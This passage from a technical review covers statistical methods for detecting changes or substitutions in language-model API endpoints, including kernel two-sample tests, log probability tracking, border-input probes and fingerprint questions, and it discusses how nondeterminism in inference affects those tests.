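MMD² ≈ δ² / (σ²(1 + 2/σ²)^(d/2 + 1))

MMD² is largest when σ² = d. Even then, a shift of δ = 1 gives an MMD² of about 0.02 for d = 16 and 0.0002 for d = 1,600. A guarantee that the estimate is within 0.005 of the true value would be enough to detect the shift at d = 16 but not at d = 1,600. The actual fluctuation in the estimate also shrinks with d, but only as 1/√d, while the signal shrinks as 1/d, so the ratio of signal to fluctuation again falls as 1/√d.

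Reddi and colleagues also objected to how alternatives, the specific changes a test has to detect, had been chosen in earlier simulations. Suppose P is centered at the origin and Q at 1 on a line. In more dimensions, Q could be centered at (1, 0, …, 0) or at (1, 1, …, 1). Earlier papers had used both without giving a reason. Power fell quickly with dimension in the first case and slowly in the second, where every added dimension brings more signal. An experimenter can make power rise, fall or stay level by choosing the alternatives.

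They proposed comparing a test's power across dimensions only on "fair" alternatives, for which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and Q stays constant as the number of dimensions, d, grows. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under P to its probability under Q, and it limits how well any test can tell the two apart. For bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1, it equals half the squared distance between the centers. Shifting one coordinate of the center by 1 gives a divergence of 1/2 however many dimensions there are, so that alternative is fair. Shifting every coordinate by 1 gives d/2, so the problem gets easier as d grows.

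Power fell as dimension increased in all four experiments on fair alternatives. Two used MMD on distributions with different means, and a third used it on distributions in which a single coordinate had a variance of 4 instead of 1. In these three, power fell at every bandwidth tested. The fourth used distance correlation, a related statistic that tests whether two variables are independent. Correcting its bias made the estimate more accurate but did not increase the test's power.

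### How much of the loss is avoidable

The falling power could mean that kernel tests are poor tests, or that the problem is simply hard. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, compared general tests, which can detect any kind of difference, with a specialized test that looks only for a shift in the average. If the average is in fact all that has changed, one would expect the general tests to do worse. They proved that MMD with a wide Gaussian kernel has the same power as the specialized test when both the dimension and the sample are large. For weak signals, that power is approximately

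Φ(nδ²/√(8d) − z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The first term is the signal-to-noise ratio calculated above. They also proved that if the noise is equal in all directions, no test can guarantee more power against a shift of a given size whose direction is unknown. Most of the loss that Reddi and colleagues documented is therefore unavoidable for a tester who has no idea what kind of shift to expect.

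A tester who has some idea of what the change will look like can do better. When an update moves only one of the 1,600 numbers, checking each number separately would take about 50 answers from each period to reach 80% power, compared with 290 for the squared distance. This uses a cut-off of 0.05/1,600 for each number to allow for the many tests (the Bonferroni correction). But if the update spreads the same total shift evenly over all 1,600 numbers, each moves only 1/40 as far. The separate tests would then detect almost nothing, while the squared distance would still need about 290 answers.

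Computing shortcuts can make the loss of power much worse. A faster version of MMD compares each answer with only two others instead of all of them. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues showed in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (2014) that this version's sample has to grow in proportion to d to detect a weak shift. For the example with 1,600 numbers, their formula gives about 79,000 answers from each period. This makes the faster version a poor choice for drift testing, because every answer costs money and a laptop can run the full comparison on a few hundred.

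### Bandwidth and the median heuristic

When a Gaussian kernel's bandwidth σ is much smaller than the typical distance between answers, every pair scores nearly zero, whether or not the two answers come from the same period. MMD² then shrinks exponentially with the dimension d. The median heuristic, the usual default, avoids this by setting σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. With independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, two points are about √(2d) apart, so σ grows with the dimension.

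When the bandwidth is much larger than the typical distance, the score e^(−r²/2σ²) is close to 1 − r²/2σ², and MMD² reduces to the squared distance between the two averages, divided by σ². Signal and noise shrink by the same factor, so the exact bandwidth stops mattering. The 2015 proof by Ramdas and colleagues covers bandwidths above the median heuristic's choice. For the median itself, and for ordinary energy distance, they had only simulations, which agreed with the theory.

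The median heuristic was the best way to choose the bandwidth in Reddi and colleagues' experiment with bell-shaped distributions and a Gaussian kernel. It worked poorly for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, when used with a Laplace kernel, in which similarity falls with distance instead of squared distance. In that case, the heuristic made MMD exponentially small, and a bandwidth proportional to d worked better.

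A wide bandwidth also makes a test that could in theory detect any change behave like a test of averages. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, calculated what MMD and energy distance can detect as the dimension d and the sample grow together. If the total sample grows more slowly than √d, both tests detect only differences in the averages and in total variance. If it grows faster than √d but more slowly than d^(3/2), they also detect differences in how the coordinates vary together. Finer differences need still more data. For an embedding with 768 coordinates, √d is about 28 and d^(3/2) is about 21,000. These are growth rates, not exact thresholds, but they suggest that a test on a few hundred answers will detect little beyond changes in averages, variances and correlations.

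Real data often violate Yan and Zhang's assumption that the number of directions in which the data vary is proportional to d. A photograph of a rotating object has thousands of pixels, but a single angle determines all of them. Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, proved that for data close to such a low-dimensional surface, power depends on the dimension of the surface and not on the number of coordinates. In their experiments, raising the resolution of images did not reduce power. The dimension of the surface still matters. For smooth distributions, detecting a squared difference half as large requires about 8 times as much data on a 4-dimensional surface and 128 times as much on a 20-dimensional one. On handwritten digits, bandwidths well below the median worked better than the median, presumably because a wide kernel blurs the fine structure of the surface.

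Text probably has some of this structure. Gao and colleagues expect it to have fewer effective dimensions than the number of possible answers suggests, because few tokens are likely at any position. But a tester who uses embeddings does not know the effective dimension in advance, and the choice of embedding model can matter as much as the number of coordinates. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026) studies a related problem, testing whether a text is related to an outcome after accounting for other information. In simulations with 5,000 observations and a yes/no outcome, tests had 55% to 97% power if they included the embeddings used to generate the relationship, and lower or similar power if they did not.

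### What happens as answers get longer

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of length by cutting a fixed number of answers to lengths between 1 and 50 tokens. The classical tests, which count identical answers, gained a little power between 1 and 5 tokens, then lost most of their power as answers got longer. Tests using the Hamming and all-substrings kernels kept much more of their power.

A longer answer contains more evidence of a change, so comparisons across answer lengths do not use fair alternatives in Reddi and colleagues' sense, which hold the amount of evidence fixed as dimension grows. For example, storing a model's weights at lower precision slightly changes token probabilities throughout the answer. If the positions varied independently, 50 affected tokens would give the Hamming statistic 50 times the signal of one token but only about seven times the noise. Exact matching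 still loses power, because it can use that evidence only if answers repeat. Even the Hamming kernel gets mostly noise from the later tokens when a change affects only the opening words, such as "Sorry" in place of "Sure". A tester can avoid much of the problem by requesting a single token per answer.

Comparing tokens with characters shows how much the representation matters. Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B against altered versions of itself on answers of up to 50 tokens, first token by token and then character by character. In the character version, they treated each answer as up to 1,000 positions with 155,063 possible values each.

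| Version of Llama-3 8B | Tokens, 10 answers per prompt | Characters, 10 per prompt | Characters, 50 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 4-bit | 93% | 38% | 100% |
| 8-bit | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Unchanged | 5% | 5% | 7% |

The answers were no longer than before, so the drop in power comes entirely from how the test represents them. The larger space is one reason, but probably not the only one. Replacing a word with a longer one shifts every later character, but it may shift later tokens by only one position or not at all. Collecting five times as many answers made up for the loss, and Gao and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per audit. Some changes were easy to detect with either representation, such as the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, for which power was 100% in both.

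Power does not always fall as answers get longer. In Gao and colleagues' setup for auditing commercial endpoints, power was generally highest on coding prompts, where answers ran to 250 tokens. The task differed as well as the length, so the higher power may not come from the extra tokens.

### Reducing the dimension first

A tester can compress the data before running the test. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to do this when testing for changes in the images a classifier receives. This is data drift rather than model drift, but the statistical problem is the same. Each image consisted of 784 or 3,072 numbers. The researchers added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one class and made other changes, then counted how often each method detected the change.

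The best method reduced each image to the classifier's ten class probabilities, tested each probability separately, and applied a Bonferroni correction. With 50 new images, it detected 47% of the changes, compared with 26% for the same kind of test on raw pixels. MMD's detection rate also rose, from 22% on raw pixels to 40% on 32 features from an untrained neural network. Overall, separate tests did about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers.

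Compression can also discard the change. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the original data vary most, and Rabanser and colleagues used it to reduce each image to 32 numbers. With 50 images, this reduction raised the detection rate of separate tests from 26% to 30%. With 10,000 images, it lowered the rate from 72% to 63%. With that much data, the tests could detect changes in the raw pixels, but some of those changes lay in the discarded directions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that a shift could leave the compressed data unchanged, but thought this unlikely unless someone arranged it deliberately.

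The most drastic way to reduce the dimension of embedded text is to keep only one number. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) reduces each pair of embedded answers to their cosine similarity, partly because of the high dimension, and tests the resulting scores. This makes the test simple, but an answer that has become ruder can get the same similarity score against the original as one that has become vaguer.

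### Learning a kernel, or combining several

Software can also learn which features distinguish the samples, instead of compressing the data in a fixed way. It trains a kernel, often one built on a neural network, to separate old answers from new ones as reliably as possible. As with a trained classifier, the test must then use answers that were not used in training, or it would find changes in a model that had not changed. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) splits its data equally between learning and testing. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) also uses separate texts for fitting its model and for testing.

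The split substantially reduces power when answers are scarce. In the example with 1,600 numbers, 290 answers from each period gave the squared distance 80% power. Using half of them for learning leaves 145 from each period for the test, and without a better kernel, power drops to about 36%. To restore power to roughly 80%, the learned kernel would have to exclude about three quarters of the uninformative numbers and keep the one that changed, after training on only 145 answers from each period. A tester could avoid the split by reusing a kernel trained on an earlier update, but that kernel would be tuned to the earlier change and might miss a new one.

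Combining several kernels is another way to avoid the split. The software computes a statistic for each kernel and merges the statistics into one, for example by putting them on a common scale and taking the largest. It then repeats the procedure on shuffled labels, which accounts for the extra chances to find a difference, so all the data can go into the test. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) reports that combining kernels can improve power significantly, but describes how best to combine them as an open question. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) merges each statistic's rank among its values under shuffled labels, so that statistics on different scales can be combined.

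Each additional kernel raises the threshold that the others must pass. Under a Bonferroni correction, a kernel with 80% power by itself would have about 46% as one of ten, if the other nine detected nothing. Setting the threshold by shuffling labels reduces this loss, because the kernels' results overlap, but does not eliminate it. Power also depends on which kernels are combined. *DUAL* (2025), which combines kernels on raw data with kernels on features learned by a neural network, compared three combination methods. All three had noticeably less power when they started from ten randomly chosen kernels than from ten chosen by rules of thumb. Combining kernels will not reveal a change that none of them is sensitive to, such as a change in which words occur together when all the kernels are Hamming kernels.

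## Tests that need only one token per answer

Requesting a single token instead of a whole answer removes most of the dimensions that weaken a test. For many changes, it still keeps much of the evidence, because a model computes all its answers from the same weights. Fine-tuning and quantization usually alter most of these weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities even of answers unrelated to the reason for the update. For example, training on computer code changed one model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. A tester can therefore choose a prompt whose answer is easy to measure precisely, without guessing what the update was for.

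Small shifts are hard to measure from sampled text because every token is a random draw. Suppose an update raises the probability that an answer starts with "I" from 50% to 51%. A tester who counts first words needs about 39,000 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change at α = 0.05. If the endpoint also returns log probabilities, the tester can read the value for "I" from a single request, and the update raises it from −0.693 to −0.673. If that value normally varies between identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.01, six requests from each period are enough.

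A longer answer contains more sampled tokens, but they are not independent, because each depends on the ones before it. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) study prompts that ask for random numbers or strings. They conclude that evidence builds up across independent requests, not within one long response.

### Log probability tracking

The method that Chauvin and colleagues call log probability tracking compares an endpoint at two times as follows.

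1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Endpoints that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request N times in each period. The controlled experiments used N = 10.
3. List every token that appears in any of the 2N responses. If a response omits one of these tokens, give it the lowest log probability in that response, because its true value cannot be higher.
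4. Average each token's log probability over the N responses from each period.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the statistic S.
6. Get the p-value for S from a permutation test that shuffles the 2N responses between the periods.

Suppose three tokens appear, with average log probabilities of −0.69, −1.20 and −2.30 in the reference set and −0.67, −1.25 and −2.32 now. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02, and their average is S = 0.03. Whether that is large depends on how much the values vary between identical requests, which the shuffling accounts for. The calculation doesn't use the token that the endpoint samples, so the randomness of sampling adds no noise.

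### TinyChange and its results

Most earlier experiments tested a few arbitrary alterations. To measure how small a change each method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. It fine-tunes the model for 1 to 512 steps with one example per step, prunes it by removing between a thousandth and all of its weights, or adds random noise to the weights. Some of the fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The researchers took the training examples from real conversations with GPT-4 because these resemble what such models already produce, which makes the change hard to detect.

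They applied TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants. They tested each variant 1,000 times against its original model, and each original 1,000 times against itself. To reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server, they processed the log probability probes in the same batches as ordinary user requests.

They report the results as AUC, the area under a plot of the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the cut-off varies. Zhang and colleagues define it equivalently as the probability that the statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

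| Method | Probes | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 prompt, 1 token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Exam questions | 100 prompts, 5 tokens | 0.878 | $332 |
| Hamming test | 25 prompts, 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. At that rate, collecting ten new responses to a prompt takes ten hours. The exam uses multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, and its statistic is the average change in accuracy per question.

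The cost advantage is certain, but the AUC advantage over the exam is less so, since the 95% intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944). AUC also averages over every false alarm rate, including rates that nobody would accept. For a single change, if the test statistic is normally distributed with the same variance with and without the change, an AUC of 0.915 corresponds to about 62% power at a 5% false alarm rate, and an AUC of 0.670 to about 15%.

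The differences are clearer for pruning. The Hamming test reached an AUC of 0.9 with half of the weights removed, and the exam reached it with a sixteenth removed. Log probability tracking reached it with 1/1,024 removed, the smallest fraction in the benchmark. The choice of prompt hardly mattered. Of 16 prompts, the longest (33 tokens) gave an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the letter "x" did.

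All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In the smallest model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them only about as far as one ordinary step. TinyChange uses the same very low learning rate for both. Developers usually train LoRA at much higher rates, so a real LoRA update may be easier to detect than those in TinyChange.

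### Border inputs

Most endpoints return only text, so a tester cannot see small shifts in probability directly. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recover much of the lost sensitivity with border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token. Their method is called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking).

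The method depends on sampling at a very low temperature. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The serving software divides the logits by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies the gaps between the logits. If only two tokens matter and their logits differ by g, the leading token has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). The table shows how this probability changes when an update increases the gap by 0.01, starting from a tie or from a gap of 1.

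| Temperature | Starting from a tie | Starting from a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At ordinary temperatures, the two kinds of prompt are about equally poor at revealing the update. At temperatures near zero, the update changes the model's answers to the tied prompt from an even split to nearly all the same, while its answer to the other prompt does not change.

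Chauvin and colleagues derive a general formula. Suppose a small change to the weights moves the logit of token i by vᵢ for each unit of change, and pᵢ is the token's probability at temperature T. The signal-to-noise ratio of one sampled token then satisfies

SNR² = (1/T²) · [Σ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σ pᵢvᵢ)²]

The bracket is the variance of the logit shifts, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This variance is zero if every logit rises by the same amount, because the probabilities stay the same. For a small change of size ε and n sampled tokens, the best possible test against a known reference distribution has power of approximately Φ(ε√n · SNR − z), where Φ and z are the same as in the formula for MMD's power.

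With two tokens, the formula reduces to SNR² = p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂)²/T². If the tokens tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so SNR² grows without limit as T approaches zero, and each halving of the temperature cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of four. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−g/T), which is faster than 1/T² grows, so SNR² falls to zero. The paper proves that, for any number of tokens, SNR² falls to zero if one token leads and grows without limit if two or more tie. The exception is a change that moves all the tied logits equally, which almost no direction of change does.

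Near-ties often behave like exact ties because computers round logits, and the logits fluctuate slightly between identical requests. Without these effects, ties would almost never occur, since logits can take any value. To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Three draws reveal a two-way tie 75% of the time and need the fewest requests per border input found, unless more than three quarters of the prompts are border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. Each model needs its own search, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another.

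### How many samples a border input needs

The simplest test on a border input reports a change if any token appears in only one of the two samples. Suppose the reference set contains 50 answers split between two tied tokens, and the tester collects three new answers.

If an update has broken the tie, the endpoint now always returns the same token. The test misses this only if all 50 reference answers happened to be that token too, which has a probability of 1/2^50. But if nothing has changed, the three new answers still all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, and the test then raises a false alarm. In general, for k tied tokens, n₁ reference answers and n₂ new ones, the false alarm rate is at most

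k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens, six new answers reduce the false alarm rate to about 3%. With three tied tokens and three new answers, the rate is much higher, because the answers include all three tokens only 22% of the time. Even under a better rule, when one of two tied tokens disappears and each period supplies n answers, the false alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least 1/2^(n+1), or about 6% for n = 3.

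Using several border inputs helps only if the tester combines the results sensibly. With five inputs and three new answers to each, reporting a change whenever all three answers to any one input agree would give a false alarm 76% of the time. Requiring such agreement on at least four of the five inputs would lower the rate to 1.6%, and an update that breaks all five ties would still trigger the alarm every time.

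Chauvin and colleagues use a graded version of this idea in their experiments. For each prompt, they compute the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two samples, and they average it over five prompts. For an even two-way tie, three new answers that agree give a distance of 1/2, and a two-to-one split gives 1/6. An unchanged model therefore averages 0.25, and a model that has lost all its ties averages 0.5. Spreading 50 requests evenly over five prompts also worked better than using all 50 on one prompt.

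On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 using five prompts with three new answers each, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The Hamming test at temperature zero, the best competing method that uses only text, reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Overall, it performed almost as well as log probability tracking, without access to log probabilities.

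### Questions with a few possible answers

Border inputs are specific to one model. To use the same probes on every model, a tester can ask simple questions with few possible answers and compare how often each answer occurs. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) put ten such questions to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, such as requests for a random number, a favorite color or a coin flip. Most models answered each of the 40 prompts 30 times. Their choices were far from random, and the most common answer typically made up 71% of the total. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, and Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered 47.

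Bruckner measures the difference between two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For a single prompt, the median was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models. To check an endpoint, the tester averages the divergence over the prompts and accepts the endpoint as genuine if the average is below a threshold.

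With all 40 prompts, this gave an AUC of 0.971. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, both rates were 7.3%. These rates rose to 10.6% with eight prompts, or about 120 requests, and to 23.3% with a single prompt. Comparing an endpoint with a reference from a different provider of the same model lowered the AUC to 0.880.

These figures are not comparable with the TinyChange results, because Bruckner had to distinguish different models rather than slightly altered copies of one model. A prompt that is excellent for telling different models apart can be poor at detecting a small change to one model. If a model answers 42 with a probability of 99.9% and an update lowers this to 99%, 30 new answers will still all be 42 about 74% of the time. Border-input theory predicts that sensitivity vanishes in this case.

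A distance threshold also doesn't provide a p-value. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compute one with a method they call distributional fingerprint auditing. It uses five questions, two in Chinese and three in English, that ask the model to choose from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colors. The tester stores 1,000 reference answers to each question and later collects 50 new answers to each, which takes 250 requests. Unusable answers count as a separate category.

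For each question, Pearson's chi-squared test compares the counts of each answer in the reference and new samples. Suppose the reference answers are 600 "red" and 400 "blue", and the new ones are 20 "red" and 30 "blue". If both samples came from the same distribution, the expected counts among the new answers, based on the pooled shares, would be about 29.5 "red" and 20.5 "blue". The test squares the difference between each observed and expected count, divides the square by the expected count, and adds up the results for both samples. The total is 7.9, which gives a p-value of 0.005.

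The Cauchy combination test then merges the p-values p₁ to p₅ into one:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(1/2 − pⱼ)]

p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing to T, and a small one contributes a large positive number. If one question has a p-value of 0.005 and the other four have 0.5, T is 12.7 and the combined p-value is 0.025, the same as under Bonferroni correction. If three questions have p-values of 0.04 and two have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.066, compared with 0.20 under Bonferroni. The method is therefore sensitive both to strong evidence from one question and to moderate evidence from several. For small p-values, the approximation holds even if the questions' results are correlated, which is likely when all the requests go to the same servers. But a p-value near 1 contributes a large negative number, so one of 0.995 would cancel one of 0.005. Miao and colleagues set a floor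 of 0.0001 under the p-values, and a ceiling is advisable too.

They tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of advertised model and substitute. The hardest substitution to detect was the Hunyuan model hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, where the p-value still averaged about 0.005. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. Only one in 16 of those comparisons involved an unchanged model, however, so the false alarm rate could still have been as high as 8%. An audit of one of these four models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting its reference set cost at most $0.96. All 240 cases were complete swaps, so they don't show whether the method could detect a few steps of fine-tuning.

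To decide how many requests to send, Zhang and colleagues run a pilot on known models. For independent requests, 1 − AUC falls exponentially as the number of requests grows, so measurements with one to four requests can predict its value for larger numbers. If it falls from 0.20 with one request to 0.10 with two, six requests should bring it below 0.01. These predictions are slightly optimistic, so the researchers add a safety margin.

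### Where one-token tests fail

Log probability tracking needs endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach (23%) did so. Providers can also refuse very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. A tester can still request 16 tokens and use only the first, but the output then costs 16 times as much.

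Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and some endpoints conceal these steps, so the first visible token is not the first one the model produced. B3IT could not be used on two endpoints for this reason. Bruckner excluded every endpoint where reasoning could not be switched off, along with several flagship models that used 40 to 60 tokens per one-word answer without showing any reasoning. Tests can still compare the answers that follow reasoning, and Miao and colleagues set reasoning to its lowest level when they could not disable it. But they allowed up to 1,024 tokens per answer, which makes the cost per request less predictable.

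Some changes do not affect the first token. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which leaves the opening words unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues consider such cases rare because most realistic changes alter the weights. But an endpoint's configuration includes more than weights. A new filter that blocks questions about weapons would not affect the answer to "x".

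These tests also raise alarms over changes that many users would consider harmless. Miao and colleagues altered the settings in 26 ways without changing the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit. The other three models often failed after some of these changes. When the system prompt asked for lowercase answers or a particular data format, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of audits. The alarms are correct, since the model's behavior did drift, but they would mislead someone checking whether the provider has swapped the model.

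A probe's position in a conversation can also affect the answer. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) collected reference answers to random-number questions in fresh conversations, then asked the same questions partway through long ones. The test wrongly flagged five of nine unchanged models as changed in more than 15% of conversations, and Gemma-3-27B in all of them. Gemma's "random" digit was 3 in 94% of answers in fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of answers in long ones. The reference answers therefore have to follow the same conversation history as the new ones.

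An alarm from a one-token test also reveals little about what changed. Log probability tracking cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Miao and colleagues can identify a substitute model by finding which model's stored answers best match the new ones. In simulations with ten answers per question, they were right 99.9% of the time. This works only if the provider has replaced the whole model with one of the stored candidates. Chauvin and colleagues recommend running the cheap test frequently and following up its alarms with more detailed tests.

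## Random variation in a model that has not changed

At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, but often it doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A drift test that ignores this kind of variation will report drift even when the model has not changed.

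### Where the variation comes from

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 also leaves 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

An unchanged language model's answers can vary with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. GPU kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation, unrelated to the kernels in MMD) divide up their sums according to batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. If a request is alone, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor has enough to do without splitting any sum, so it adds a,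 b, c and d in turn. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see. Variation is commonly blamed on a GPU's processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is wrong for language models, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

Other serving decisions have the same effect, including splitting a long prompt into pieces and reusing stored calculations from an earlier request that began the same way (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Vosti*). Changing the number or version of the GPUs can also significantly change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

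*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured how far token probabilities move between runs. In all four models tested, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The way logits convert to probabilities explains most of this. If rounding shifts the gap between two logits by 0.01, a probability of 50% moves by 0.25 percentage points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.01 percentage points. Border inputs depend on near-ties, so they are especially exposed to this variation.

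A single different token can change everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but they usually diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

Some models can't be run at temperature zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the temperature setting and that DeepSeek's accepts it with no effect.

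### What identical answers cost

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them to generate 1,000 answers to the same prompt, all the answers were identical. But these kernels can be slower because they don't use the fastest method for each batch. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with batch-invariant ones.

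*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reported that deterministic mode slowed SGLang, a widely used serving program, by 34% on average, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Later measurements showed larger slowdowns. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74%. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of 11 required determinism, the whole batch slowed by 56%. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the deterministic modes of SGLang and its competitor vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

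Faster methods now exist. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and pad every batch to the same size while the model is generating. Xin and colleagues prevent the batch from affecting which kernel the software selects, and their method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. *EigenAI* (2026) reports an increase in running time of about 1.8%.

Adoption of batch-invariant inference has been uneven. In vLLM, the operator has to switch it on, according to the *Batch Invariance* documentation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels throughout training and inference, with "minimal performance overhead". But according to *GYROval* (2026), hosted endpoints don't guarantee determinism, and Anthropic's documentation warns that results can differ even at temperature zero.

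The available deterministic modes also don't remove all variation. Qin and colleagues tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes on the small model Gemma3-4B. All four gave different logits in some cases when the researchers changed the batch, split the prompt differently or reused stored calculations. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover different hardware or kernel versions. If an endpoint were fully deterministic, a single changed log probability would prove that something in the configuration had changed, but outside testers can't yet count on having such an endpoint.

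### How much unchanged models vary

Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 math problems (2.5%). *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of several models and found that 5.4% of 4,116 results flipped, with rates from 0% to 10.9% across models. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average score, but they all count in a question-by-question comparison.

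In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. The result was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Identical answers would give 0.03 to 0.05, not zero, because they still count as one distinct answer. The Llama figure is puzzling because Nicholson ran the model one request at a time on a single GPU, which should produce identical answers.

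If another model grades the answers, its grading also varies. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a grader scored answer relevance at 0.49 in one run and 0.41 in another, though the answers in both runs were based on identical retrieved text.

A model's performance may also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no long-term trend, but scores rose and fell in cycles with a total range of 0.14. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers use methods that need less computation when servers are busy, but did not observe this directly.

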